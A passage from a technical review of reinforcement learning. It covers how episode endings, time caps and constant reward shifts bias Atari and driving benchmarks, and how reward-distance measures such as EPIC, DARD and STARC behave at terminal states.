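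Machado and colleagues accept that ending episodes at a lost life could teach an agent to avoid dying, but they cite a 2016 paper noting that it can also lower performance. They recommend ending episodes only at game over, partly because the number of lives is information specific to each game. According to *Misc Wrappers*, a Farama Foundation reference page for an older version of Gymnasium, the software's default follows this advice, with the option to end an episode at a lost life turned off. If a user turns it on, the software reports each lost life as a termination.

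Episode length also affects how much training data an agent gets. The first benchmarks trained agents for a fixed number of episodes, but in many games a better player lasts longer, so agents that learned quickly also received more data. Machado and colleagues recommend counting frames instead. The same recommendation applies to comparisons of reward functions, because an agent whose reward encourages survival has probably trained on more frames after the same number of episodes.

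### Why the curiosity researchers hid the ending

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents without using the points from the game. Their reward was the agent's own prediction error. One network turns each observation $x$ into a short list of features $\phi(x)$. Another network, $f$, takes the current observation and the chosen action and predicts the features of the next observation. The reward is the squared error:

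$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2 .$$

The reward is the squared error of the agent's predictions, so it is never negative. It is high where the agent has spent little time or where events are complicated, and it shrinks as the predictions improve. The researchers divided it by a running estimate of how much the returns varied, which doesn't change its sign. If death ended the episode, the agent would therefore be biased toward survival, regardless of what it had learned to predict.

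Burda and colleagues say the end-of-episode signal leaks information about the true reward. They write that a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in some games, such as Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and loses a life when the ball gets past. An agent that tries to prolong the episode has to keep returning the ball, which breaks bricks and scores points. The +1 reward only biases the agent towards survival, while the information that missing the ball is bad comes from the termination rule.

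The paper gives no scores for the +1 reward, which may not work in Breakout unless the software launches the ball automatically. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) points out that the player has to press a button, usually Fire, to start the game. An agent that never presses it never loses a life, so waiting forever would be an optimal policy under the +1 reward.

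### What death costs when the game restarts

To remove the leak, Burda and colleagues always bootstrapped at a game over, so the target became

$$y = r + \gamma V(s_{\text{start}}),$$

where $s_{\text{start}}$ is the first state of the next game. The agent's experience then has an infinite horizon. Death is an ordinary transition, and the agent has a reason to avoid it only if what follows is too predictable.

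Suppose the opening of a game has become predictable and gives a curiosity reward of 0.5 per step for 50 steps, after which the agent reaches newer territory with a reward of 1 per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a restart is worth about 80 in discounted reward. The table compares the discounted reward an agent loses by dying under the two treatments.

| Reward if the agent stays alive | Loss if death ends the return | Loss if death leads to the start |
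|---|---|---|
| +1 on every step, in every part of the game | 100 | 0 |
| Curiosity reward of 1 per step | 100 | 20 |
| Curiosity reward of 0.3 per step | 30 | −50 (a gain) |

With the infinite horizon, a constant reward gives the agent no reason to stay alive, because every policy has the same return. A curious agent still avoids death while it is in parts of the game that are new to it, but if the rest of the game has become more predictable than the opening, it earns more reward by dying and starting again.

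Burda and colleagues found that their agents avoided dying, and they attribute this to the predictability of the game's opening. In Breakout, a half-broken wall is harder to predict than a full one, and losing the game restores the full wall, so a reward for novelty mildly penalizes losing. Hiding the end-of-episode signal therefore doesn't remove all the information about the task that a death provides, because the game's designers chose to send a losing player back to the beginning.

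### Curious agents compared with random ones

The study covered 48 Atari games. $\phi$ was either a network with fixed random weights or one trained to infer which action the agent had taken between two observations. The curious agent collected more points than a random agent in 75% of the games with the trained features and in 70% with the random features. A figure caption in the same paper gives about 71% and 67% for most of the training period.

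These shares don't show how large the lead was in each game. An agent that had learned nothing useful would also beat a random agent by luck in about 24 of the 48 games, compared with the 36 observed. Still, random play is a fairer comparison here than it would be in an experiment with ordinary endings. Under the infinite horizon, a constant reward gives all actions the same value, so an agent trained on it should play more or less at random, and survival bias can't explain the gain over random play.

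Curiosity also failed in some games, and in Atlantis and Ice Hockey the curious agents could do worse than random. Toromanoff and colleagues list Atlantis among the easy games in which trained agents never die and the score grows with playing time. A survival bias would probably have helped in Atlantis, so the same curiosity reward might have looked much better if the researchers had ended the return at game over. In Pong, episodes grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising bounces instead of winning points.

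### Deliberate game overs

An infinite horizon suits a curiosity reward better than it suits the game's own points. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) describes a player who tries a difficult jump to reach a suspected secret room. If a game over cuts off all future reward, the agent may become too cautious to try the jump. But a curious player who fails really loses only the time needed to get back to the same place.

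In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms where points are rare, agents that received only a curiosity reward explored more rooms when the return continued past game over. One such run reached 21 rooms. When agents also received the game's points, continuing the curiosity return past game over still increased the number of rooms explored, but the average score stayed about the same.

They did not let the return from game points continue, because an agent could then collect an early reward, lose on purpose and repeat. Suppose one point is available on step 30. One policy takes it and restarts at once, while another plays on and earns a further point every 100 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are:

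| Policy | Game over ends the return | Return continues past game over |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first point and restart | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Play on | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Burda and colleagues therefore estimated two values and added them, $V = V_E + V_I$. The value of the game's points, $V_E$, stops at game over, while the value of the curiosity reward, $V_I$, continues past it. Using different horizons in the same training run makes sense because a game over ends the attempt to score, but the agent can still see something new afterward. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

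### Time caps and human records

Machado and colleagues stopped each game after 18,000 frames, or 5 minutes, while most later papers allowed 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that when an agent never dies, as in Atlantis or the racing game Enduro, its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. Such an agent scores about six times as much with a 30-minute cap as with a 5-minute cap, although it plays no better.

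They measured the effect across 58 games with Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, and Rainbow-IQN, their own extension of Rainbow. They scored the agents on a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%.

| Time cap | Rainbow: median, mean | Rainbow-IQN: median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35%, 14.9% | 2.61%, 17.6% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61%, 17.1% | 2.81%, 20.2% |
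| None | 2.83%, 24.5% | 3.13%, 30.9% |

Rainbow-IQN has a higher median score than Rainbow whenever both have the same cap on episode length. But its median with a 5-minute cap equals Rainbow's with a 30-minute cap, and Rainbow without a cap slightly beats Rainbow-IQN with a 30-minute cap. Changing the cap therefore affects the median about as much as changing the algorithm. Rainbow-IQN's lead is also uncertain, because most games had only one training run per algorithm and repeated runs on 14 games varied by about 0.2 percentage points.

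The means without a cap depend partly on a value the researchers chose. Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, so they set its result in each game at 200%. These three games contribute about 10 of the 30.9 percentage points.

A shared cap on episode length makes lengths more equal, but it can hide real differences between agents. Toromanoff and colleagues note that the best agents had almost identical scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all reached the 30-minute limit. They recommend removing the cap and stopping a game only after 5 minutes without reward. The 5-minute rule is needed because an emulator bug can leave a game such as BattleZone running forever.

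Caps also distort comparisons with people, whose record scores often took several hours of play. The choice of human baseline matters even more. In Breakout, random play scores 1.5, the usual human baseline is 30.5 and the record is 864. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%, Rainbow-IQN's score of 175 is about 600% if the human score is the usual baseline, but only 20% if it is the record. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) raises the same objection to later agents that beat the usual baseline in all 57 games of the standard set.

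The effect of life loss is harder to isolate. When Toromanoff and colleagues re-evaluated Rainbow under the rules that Machado and colleagues recommend, its median fell from the originally reported 4.20% to 2.61%. Those rules end training episodes only at game over, but they also repeat some actions at random and make all 18 controller actions available in every game, so the drop reflects the combined effect of these changes.

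### A constant reward under the same ending rule

A Breakout score far above random play doesn't by itself show that a new reward function captures something about the game, because the agent may score well just by surviving. For example, an agent trained on the new reward might score 120, compared with 1.5 for random play. If the same algorithm scores 110 with a reward of +1 per step, survival may explain nearly all of the result. In a game where success ends the episode, the corresponding test is a reward of −1 per step. Researchers should train on both constants when they don't know which sign helps.

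The constant reward should have the same ending rule as the reward under test. A constant reward of +1 gives an agent much more guidance if every lost life ends the episode than if only the last one does. The rule that stops a game after 5 minutes without points can also leak information about scoring if the program treats the stop as a termination, because the agent then has to score occasionally to keep collecting the constant reward. This leak is weak at a discount factor of 0.99 because the agent gives almost no weight to events thousands of steps away.

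Researchers can also avoid the problem by hiding the ending or by running every game for a fixed number of steps, as the seals benchmark environments do. In 2025, Chirra and colleagues still let episodes vary in length in their simplified Atari games. Training the same agent on a constant positive reward would help show how much of the always-positive formula's success in their version of Space Invaders came simply from rewarding the agent for surviving.

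## Measuring the distance between reward functions directly

To compare a new reward with a constant one, as in the Atari games, researchers have to train an agent on each. Several other methods calculate the distance between two reward functions from a sample of environment steps, without training an agent. These methods define returns over tasks that never end. Anyone who applies them to episodes that end must decide what reward each function assigns afterwards, and that decision alone can change the result from perfect agreement to complete opposition.

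### What training can't reveal

Gleave and colleagues objected to the rollout method because it is slow, counts failures of training as failures of the reward, and tests the reward only in the environment where the policy trains. They illustrate the last problem with two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, both functions have the same best policy, so training doesn't distinguish them. If the agent may slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour along the top row, incurring a penalty of 1 there to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4.

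A direct distance could also help when nobody knows the true reward. Researchers could learn several reward functions from different data or with different algorithms, then group the ones that are close together. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward functions in a large group are more likely to be correct, because several methods produced similar results.

Such a distance has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one of these. Another is potential shaping, which gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

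$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Designers use it to give an agent hints, for example by setting a higher potential nearer the goal. Over $T$ steps the additions cancel in pairs, leaving only the two ends of the trajectory:

$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) .$$

In an infinite-horizon discounted task, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Every policy's return from a given start state then changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved the converse, that an added reward without the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ changes the best policy in some environment.

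### Correlating the returns of episodes

The simplest of the distances is Episode Return Correlation (ERC), which Gleave and colleagues devised as a baseline. It needs a sample of episodes and the return of each one under both reward functions. If $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of returns, the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}} .$$

This quantity, the Pearson distance, is 0 when the returns rise together along a straight line, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Adding a constant to all the returns, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change it.

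Adding a constant to each reward is different. Take the rewards from the first section, A with −1 per step and B = A + 2, and add a trajectory of 5 steps to those of 3 and 8. (Two trajectories alone would always give a correlation of 1 or −1.)

| Steps after the goal | Returns under A | Returns under B | Correlation | ERC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | −3, −5, −8 | 3, 5, 8 | −1 | 1 |
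| Horizon of 10, A pays 0 and B pays 2 | −3, −5, −8 | 17, 15, 12 | +1 | 0 |

The same two functions are as far apart as possible in one row and equivalent in the other. Discounting changes neither result.

Less extreme rewards give values in between. For a shift of $c$ per step, without discounting, the correlation between the old and new returns is

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G) + c\,\operatorname{Cov}(G,T)}{\sigma(G)\;\sigma(G+cT)},$$

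where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the sample. As $c$ grows, $\rho$ approaches the correlation between return and length in the original data. In a sample of Hopper episodes, where the longer ones usually score higher, a large positive shift hardly affects ERC. In a maze it can reverse the sign. ERC results from samples that mix short and long episodes, including the driving rewards in the next section, therefore depend partly on which lengths happen to be in the sample.

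Potential shaping also distorts ERC when episodes start in different states, because the leftover $-\Phi(s_0)$ then varies between episodes. Gleave and colleagues show that if the starting state is random, shaping can push ERC towards 0 or 1 for any two reward functions.

They add that ERC is unaffected by shaping if the first and last states are fixed. Fixing those states isn't quite enough for episodes of finite length, because the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ still depends on the length $T$. In the maze, for example, all three trajectories can share a start and a goal, and the constant of 2 is a form of shaping (explained later in this section), yet the distance is 1. The claim holds if the length is also fixed, if the last state has a potential of 0, or if there is no discounting.

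### Removing the shaping first

Gleave and colleagues' main proposal, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), works on single steps instead of whole episodes.

1. Choose a coverage distribution, which is a sample of transitions $(s,a,s')$ on which to compare the functions. It might come from an agent that acts at random.
2. Choose a distribution of states and one of actions, usually the states and actions in the same sample. Let $S$ and $S'$ be states drawn independently from the first, and $A$ an action drawn from the second.
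3. Convert each reward function to a standard, or canonical, form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr] .$$

4. Calculate the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution.

The averages in step 3 estimate how much potential each state carries and take it out again. To check this, let the reward be nothing but shaping, and let $m$ be the average potential. The four terms add up to

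$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma m-\Phi(s')\bigr] - \bigl[\gamma m-\Phi(s)\bigr] - \gamma\bigl[\gamma m-m\bigr] = 0 .$$

Because the canonical form is linear, shaping added to any other reward disappears in the same way. Step 4 then removes differences of scale. EPIC gives a distance of 0.27 between Path and Cliff, even though training on either one in the grid without slipping would produce the same behaviour.

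The transitions in step 3 of EPIC don't have to be possible. EPIC pairs $s$ with randomly drawn next states, however far away they are. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a transition that can't happen in training might be possible after deployment.

### PointMass and PointMaze

PointMass is a simulated agent that accelerates left or right on a line, with the goal of reaching the middle. One hand-written reward gives 1 close to the middle and 0 elsewhere, and another is an equivalent, shaped version of it. The distance between the two was below 0.001 when measured with EPIC but 0.56 with ERC, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37 between their returns. Gleave and colleagues attribute the ERC error to the random starting positions. A third method, which searches for the nearest equivalent function by gradient descent, gave 0.58.

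Training policies for 25 comparisons in this task took over four hours. EPIC took just under two hours with a large sample and 17 seconds with a small one.

PointMaze is a harder test that uses learned rewards. A point must get around a wall to reach a goal, and the wall is in a different place in the test version. The researchers learned rewards by regression on the true reward values, from preferences between short clips, and with two versions of AIRL, the adversarial method from the section on imitation. They also wrote a deliberately misleading reward, Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The table gives each function's distance from the true reward and the average true return of policies trained on that function.

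| Reward function | EPIC, random sample | EPIC, mixed sample | ERC, random sample | ERC, expert sample | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.36 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.52 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
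| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a small EPIC distance also yielded good policies, including in the test maze. Four reward functions in one maze are weak evidence for a general rule, though the gap between the good pair and the bad pair is wide.

On randomly generated steps, EPIC placed Mirage closer to the true reward than either of the good learned rewards, but a policy trained on Mirage did about as badly as one trained on the worst reward. The distance became large only when the sample came from an agent that switched between expert and random behaviour and so reached the trap. A sample that leaves out the time after an episode ends has a similar gap in coverage.

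### A constant shift as a potential

Gleave and colleagues treat a constant shift as a special case of potential shaping. Give every state the potential

$$\Phi = \frac{c}{\gamma-1},$$

and the shaping term is $\gamma\Phi-\Phi = c$ on every step. For a shift of 2 at $\gamma = 0.9$, the potential is −20 everywhere.

Reward function A gives −1 per step before the goal and 0 in the absorbing state after it, while B gives +1 per step before the goal. If B gives 2 per step in the absorbing state, it equals A plus 2 everywhere. It is then a shaped version of A, and EPIC correctly gives a distance of 0. But most software gives zero reward after the goal, whatever the reward function. B is then exactly −A, and EPIC gives a distance of 1, provided that the sample includes the absorbing state with these rewards.

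A smaller version of the delivery game shows what happens with less uniform rewards. The van is on a road and can drive on for a reward of −1, deliver for 50, or hit a sheep for −50. Delivering and hitting a sheep both end the episode, each in its own absorbing state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the best policy delivers at once, for a return of 50, and the worst drives on forever, for −100. If we add 2 to all three rewards but leave the reward in the absorbing states unchanged, driving on forever has a return of 100 and delivering at once has a return of only 52, so the worst policy under the original reward is the best under the shifted one.

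We need a sample of steps to calculate EPIC here. Suppose 80% of the steps are driving on, 5% are deliveries, 5% are collisions, and 5% are in each of the two absorbing states.

| What EPIC uses | Maze: A and A + 2 | Delivery: original and shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Only steps before the end, with the shift in every reward it looks up | Undefined | 0 |
| Absorbing states, shift added there as well | 0 | 0 |
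| Absorbing states, 0 under both functions | 1 | 0.025 |

The first row has no distance for the maze because each reward function is constant, and correlation with a constant is undefined. In the delivery game, the first row is wrong for software that stops giving reward when the episode ends, because it lists two functions as equivalent although their best policies are opposites.

The first row is easy to produce by accident. Recorded episodes stop at the last real step, so a sample drawn from them contains no absorbing steps. EPIC still has to evaluate $R(s',A,S')$ when $s'$ is the final state, so the program uses whatever the reward formula returns there, which probably includes the constant.

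Even the correct value in the last row, 0.025, is small because Pearson correlation gives most weight to the large rewards, and a change of 2 on an ordinary step is small next to a range of 100. That change still matters to the agent because it occurs on every step.

Gleave and colleagues prove that if policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are optimal for reward functions $R_A$ and $R_B$, the return lost under $R_A$ by using $\pi_B$ is at most

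$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B) .$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the root mean square of the rewards in the sample. $K$ must be large enough that, for every transition and at every time, $K$ times the transition's share of the sample is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition. A van that has delivered stays in the absorbing state with probability 1. If the sample contains no such steps, no finite $K$ is large enough, so the theorem doesn't apply to the 0 in the first row. In the last row, $K$ is 20 and the bound is about 12,700, while the actual loss is 150, so the bound holds but is too loose to be a useful warning.

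### What potential an ending may have

Shaping adds $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the discounted return of a $T$-step episode. If nothing comes after $s_T$, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ stays in the return. Shaping can then change the best policy, because this term depends on when and where the episode ended. With $\Phi = -20$ in every state and $\gamma = 0.9$, shaping adds $20(1-0.9^T)$ to the return, the same amount as adding 2 to the reward at every step.

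One way to remove the leftover is to keep applying the shaping after the episode ends. Each step from the absorbing state to itself then adds a reward of $(\gamma-1)\,\Phi(s_T)$. The discounted sum of these rewards from time $T$ is $-\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which cancels the leftover term. Ng and colleagues' definition works this way when $\gamma<1$. As the lecture notes *Inverse RL* reproduce it, the definition exempts one special state only when there is no discounting.

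If the software stops paying at the end, the other way is to require

$$\Phi(s_T) = 0 \quad\text{in every terminal state.}$$

Without discounting, it is enough for all terminal states to have the same potential, as long as every episode ends. With discounting, that shared potential must be 0, because any other value is multiplied by $\gamma^T$, which varies with episode length.

The condition shows how to make the constant harmless in the maze. If the potential stays at −20 in ordinary states but is 0 at the goal, each ordinary step still gains 2, but the last one gains 20, which is the discounted value of 2 per step forever at $\gamma = 0.9$. A 3-step trajectory then gains $2 + 1.8 + 0.81\times 20 = 20$, as does a trajectory of any other length. The agent receives the rest of the stream as a lump sum when it finishes, so it has no reason to delay.

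Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an earlier paper on constant shifts missed this condition. They also require a potential of 0 when a time limit truncates an episode, which is correct if the algorithm treats the time limit as termination. If the algorithm instead bootstraps from the last state, that state's estimated value under the shaped reward is already lower by $\Phi(s_T)$. This cancels the leftover shaping term, so setting the potential to 0 would introduce an error.

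### Equivalent rewards that train differently

Meeting the terminal condition protects the best policy, but not the speed of learning. Müller and Kudenko shift a potential by a constant in all states except terminal ones:

$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) + \frac{b}{\gamma-1} .$$

This adds $b$ to every ordinary step and $b/(1-\gamma)$ to the step that ends the episode. In theory, the optimal policy is the same for every $b$. But at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $b = 1$, the last step gains 100, and an untrained agent receives this bonus long before it learns that balancing well would give a higher return.

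They tested this on CartPole with DQN, the algorithm from the Atari experiments. The basic potential rises as the pole gets closer to upright. With $b$ at 0 or below, agents learned faster and ended with a better policy than agents without shaping. With $b$ above 0, performance stayed close to zero throughout. Each curve is an average of ten training runs.

The pattern was reversed in Mountain Car, where the episode ends when the agent succeeds. Of the values tried, only 0 and 1 let the agent solve the task reliably, and 1 worked best. A one-time reward for ending the episode draws an agent early in training toward the goal in Mountain Car, but toward letting the pole fall in CartPole.

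A proof in Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain this result. It shows that shaping has the same effect on a learner as adding the potential to its initial value estimates. With $b = 1$, the CartPole agent in effect starts with estimates about 100 lower for every ordinary state than without shaping, while the value of a fallen pole stays at 0. Enough experience would correct these estimates. The proof concerns simpler learners than DQN, whose network also changes its estimates for states it hasn't visited, so the proof explains the direction of the result better than its size.

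In a grid world with a penalty of 1 per step, Müller and Kudenko found a further problem at the time limit. Their rule also gives the lump sum when an episode is truncated. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time and never learned to reach the goal within the training budget.

A correct distance of 0 between two reward functions means that they have the same best policies. Agents trained on them may still perform differently, because an agent with limited training may end up close to the best policy under one function and far from it under the other.

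### Using only steps that can happen

EPIC's random pairs of states can make its comparisons unreliable when the rewards come from a neural network, because some pairs are impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The network was never trained on such a step, so its output is arbitrary, but EPIC still includes it in the average.

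Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to draw plausible next states instead. $S'$ is now a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ one that can follow $s'$:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\bigr] .$$

The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but those states are close together. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than EPIC for learned reward functions. However, a DARD distance applies only to environments that behave like the model.

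Like EPIC, DARD defines returns as infinite sums, and a constant added to the reward cancels in its formula. It can handle episodes that end, provided the transition model includes an absorbing state and the reward functions have the right values there. In the maze, it then gives the same distance as EPIC, either 0 or 1. A transition model learned from recordings that stop at the terminal state has no data about what follows, so someone has to add the absorbing state by hand.

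### Distances tied to the ordering of policies

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, set a stricter standard. They want a distance that is small if, and only if, following one reward function can do little damage under the other. Their family of measures, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), first puts each reward function in a canonical form, then divides it by its size, and finally measures the distance between the results. One of their canonical forms is

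$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\bigl[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S') - V^{\pi}(s)\bigr],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of a state under some fixed policy $\pi$, for instance one that acts at random, and $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$ and $a$. This is the advantage of the action, or how much better it is than what $\pi$ does on average. Unlike EPIC and DARD, the formula also removes differences in how a reward is divided among the possible next states, which don't matter if the expected reward is the same.

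Any STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order in the given environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove a bound for any two policies of which the second is at least as good under $R_2$. Switching from the first to the second costs, under $R_1$, at most

$$U \times (\text{range of returns under } R_1) \times d(R_1,R_2),$$

for some constant $U$. A matching lower bound holds with another constant. EPIC has no guarantee of this form, because its own bound depends on the size of the rewards, which shaping can inflate without affecting the returns that policies can reach relative to each other.

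In random environments with 32 states, the researchers compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions and calculated the loss from optimising the wrong one. The correlation with this loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for the comparable STARC measure. Results were more mixed in Reacher, a simulated arm. The measure ranked four altered rewards sensibly, but it estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy as 0.90 on a scale up to 2, when it should have been 0. The researchers think the sampling noise adds up instead of cancelling.

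STARC also assumes discounted returns over an infinite horizon, but its value function makes endings harder to overlook. If the researcher estimates $V^\pi$ with the usual value of 0 after termination, the canonical form accounts for the rewards that an ending cuts off. In the maze, STARC then measures A and B as exact opposites. The canonical form removes a constant added to the reward only if that constant also continues in the absorbing state.

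The size of a STARC distance is still hard to interpret. For the small delivery game, with a random policy as $\pi$, the STARC distance between the original and shifted rewards is 0.034 out of 2. Yet the optimal policy for the shifted reward has a return of −100 under the original reward, which is the worst possible, while the best possible is 50. $U$ must therefore be at least 29 in this game. The guarantee holds, but a reader who doesn't know $U$ can't tell whether a distance of 0.034 is safe.

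### When most transitions are missing

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue that estimating STARC's value functions can take nearly as much computation as the training that these distances are meant to avoid. Their main concern is missing data. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time makes fewer than 400 different transitions. If rewards are available only for recorded transitions, many of the rewards that EPIC averages over are missing.

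The paper demonstrates the effect with eight states and a reward that is constant apart from random shaping. A perfect canonical form would map every shaped version of this reward to the same value. EPIC did so when all transitions were available, but the standard deviation of its result was 2.84 when a third of them were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

Nyanhongo and colleagues' Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) has the same two stages as EPIC and DARD, but its canonical form uses seven averages instead of three. Most of the averages run over states that follow one another in the data. The extra averages cancel the shaping that this choice would otherwise leave behind. They report that SRRD grouped rewards from the same agent together more reliably than EPIC or DARD across grid worlds, StarCraft II, hospital records and other data.

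SRRD's definition mentions terminal states only to exclude them from one of its averages, so that every state in that average is also the start of some recorded step. Nyanhongo and colleagues say this makes little difference in long tasks, where terminal states are few. The exclusion keeps the averages computable but doesn't supply a reward for the time after an episode ends. The formula's coefficients add up to zero, so a constant added to every reward cancels here too when all the averages are available. If 2 were added to the reward for every step in the recorded deliveries, SRRD would give a distance of 0 between the original and altered rewards, whether or not the van can go on earning after it arrives.

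## Driving rewards: comparing a crash with standing still

The distances in the previous section compare one reward function with another, so using them to check a reward function requires a second one that people already trust. Driving has no such reward function, but people do agree on how to rank some trips. Almost everyone would rather leave a car parked than have it crash halfway to its destination. An auditor can therefore calculate the return of each trip by hand and check that the parked car scores higher. However, a parked car never finishes its trip, so its return depends on the horizon over which rewards are added up.

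### Nine published reward functions

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks for hand-written reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Of the ten papers they studied closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination rules and step length. They obtained the missing details for the other nine by correspondence.

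A collision appears to be impossible in one of the ten tasks. For each of the other nine, Knox and colleagues estimated the return when the car reaches its destination, when it drives well until it crashes halfway, and when it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give the drive that ends in a crash a higher return than staying parked.

One example is the reward function that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017 with the driving simulator CARLA. It gives 1 point per metre of progress, subtracts 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecks the car, and subtracts 2 points for swerving fully out of the lane. A car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route gets a return of 501 and a parked car gets 0, so the crash would need an extra penalty of more than 501 points to rank below the parked car.

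The auditors summed rewards without discounting, which they consider correct for tasks that end. However, training in nearly all the papers used a discount factor, usually 0.99. The auditors counted a parked car's rewards up to each paper's time limit, except in one case where they assumed a limit.

### The indifference point

Two reward functions rank the parked car above the crash, but they may still give a high expected return to a policy that crashes often. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the mixture of successful and crashing trips that has the same expected return as standing still. If $p$ is the probability of success, then at this indifference point

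$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-p = \frac{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{idle}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{crash}}} .$$

Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward function for crossing an intersection gives −0.01 per 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. The estimated returns are 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash, and −1 for a car that waits until the 20-second limit. Crossing therefore has a higher expected return than waiting as long as the probability of a crash is below 1.8/10.9, or 16.5%.

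The auditors then convert this probability to a distance. There are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for each crash, and the crashing car covers half a trip, so on a route of length $L$ the distance per collision is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac12\right) L .$$

For Isele and colleagues' 20-metre crossing, this gives 0.11 km. The strictest of the nine reward functions gives 1.02 km. It comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 method by Cai and colleagues for driving through crowds.

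For comparison, Knox and colleagues used the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash more often per kilometre than any other age group. They multiplied that rate by 37 to represent drunk driving. Under each of the nine reward functions, a policy could crash more often than this and still score as well as one that stands still. Under the LeTS-Drive reward function, it could crash about 2,000 times as often.

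The comparison is rough because intersections and crowds are probably more dangerous per kilometre than the average road, and police reports miss minor collisions. One of the nine tasks is also a racing game, which the auditors say nobody should judge by real-world standards. But a factor of 2,000 leaves room for a lot of error. In Isele and colleagues' task, one collision per 2,000 km is one crash in 100,000 crossings. To set that standard, the reward function's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000.

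A penalty that large could prevent an agent from learning to drive. An untrained policy crashes so often that standing still is better, and the agent may never learn to do anything else, like a walking robot with an oversized survival bonus. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value as the driving improves.

### One reward function, two time limits

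Suppose a reward function gives −1 per step and −100 for a crash, which ends the episode. A car that crashes on its first step gets a return of −100. With a time limit of 50 steps, a parked car gets −50, so the reward function passes the audit. With a limit of 200 steps, the parked car gets −200, so it fails. Termination acted as a hidden penalty for a walking robot that fell, but here it lets the crashed car avoid the later step penalties.

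The indifference point moves too. If a successful trip takes 20 steps and returns −20, the results are:

| Time limit | Parked car | Immediate crash | Tolerated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | −25 | −100 | 6% |
| 50 steps | −50 | −100 | 37.5% |
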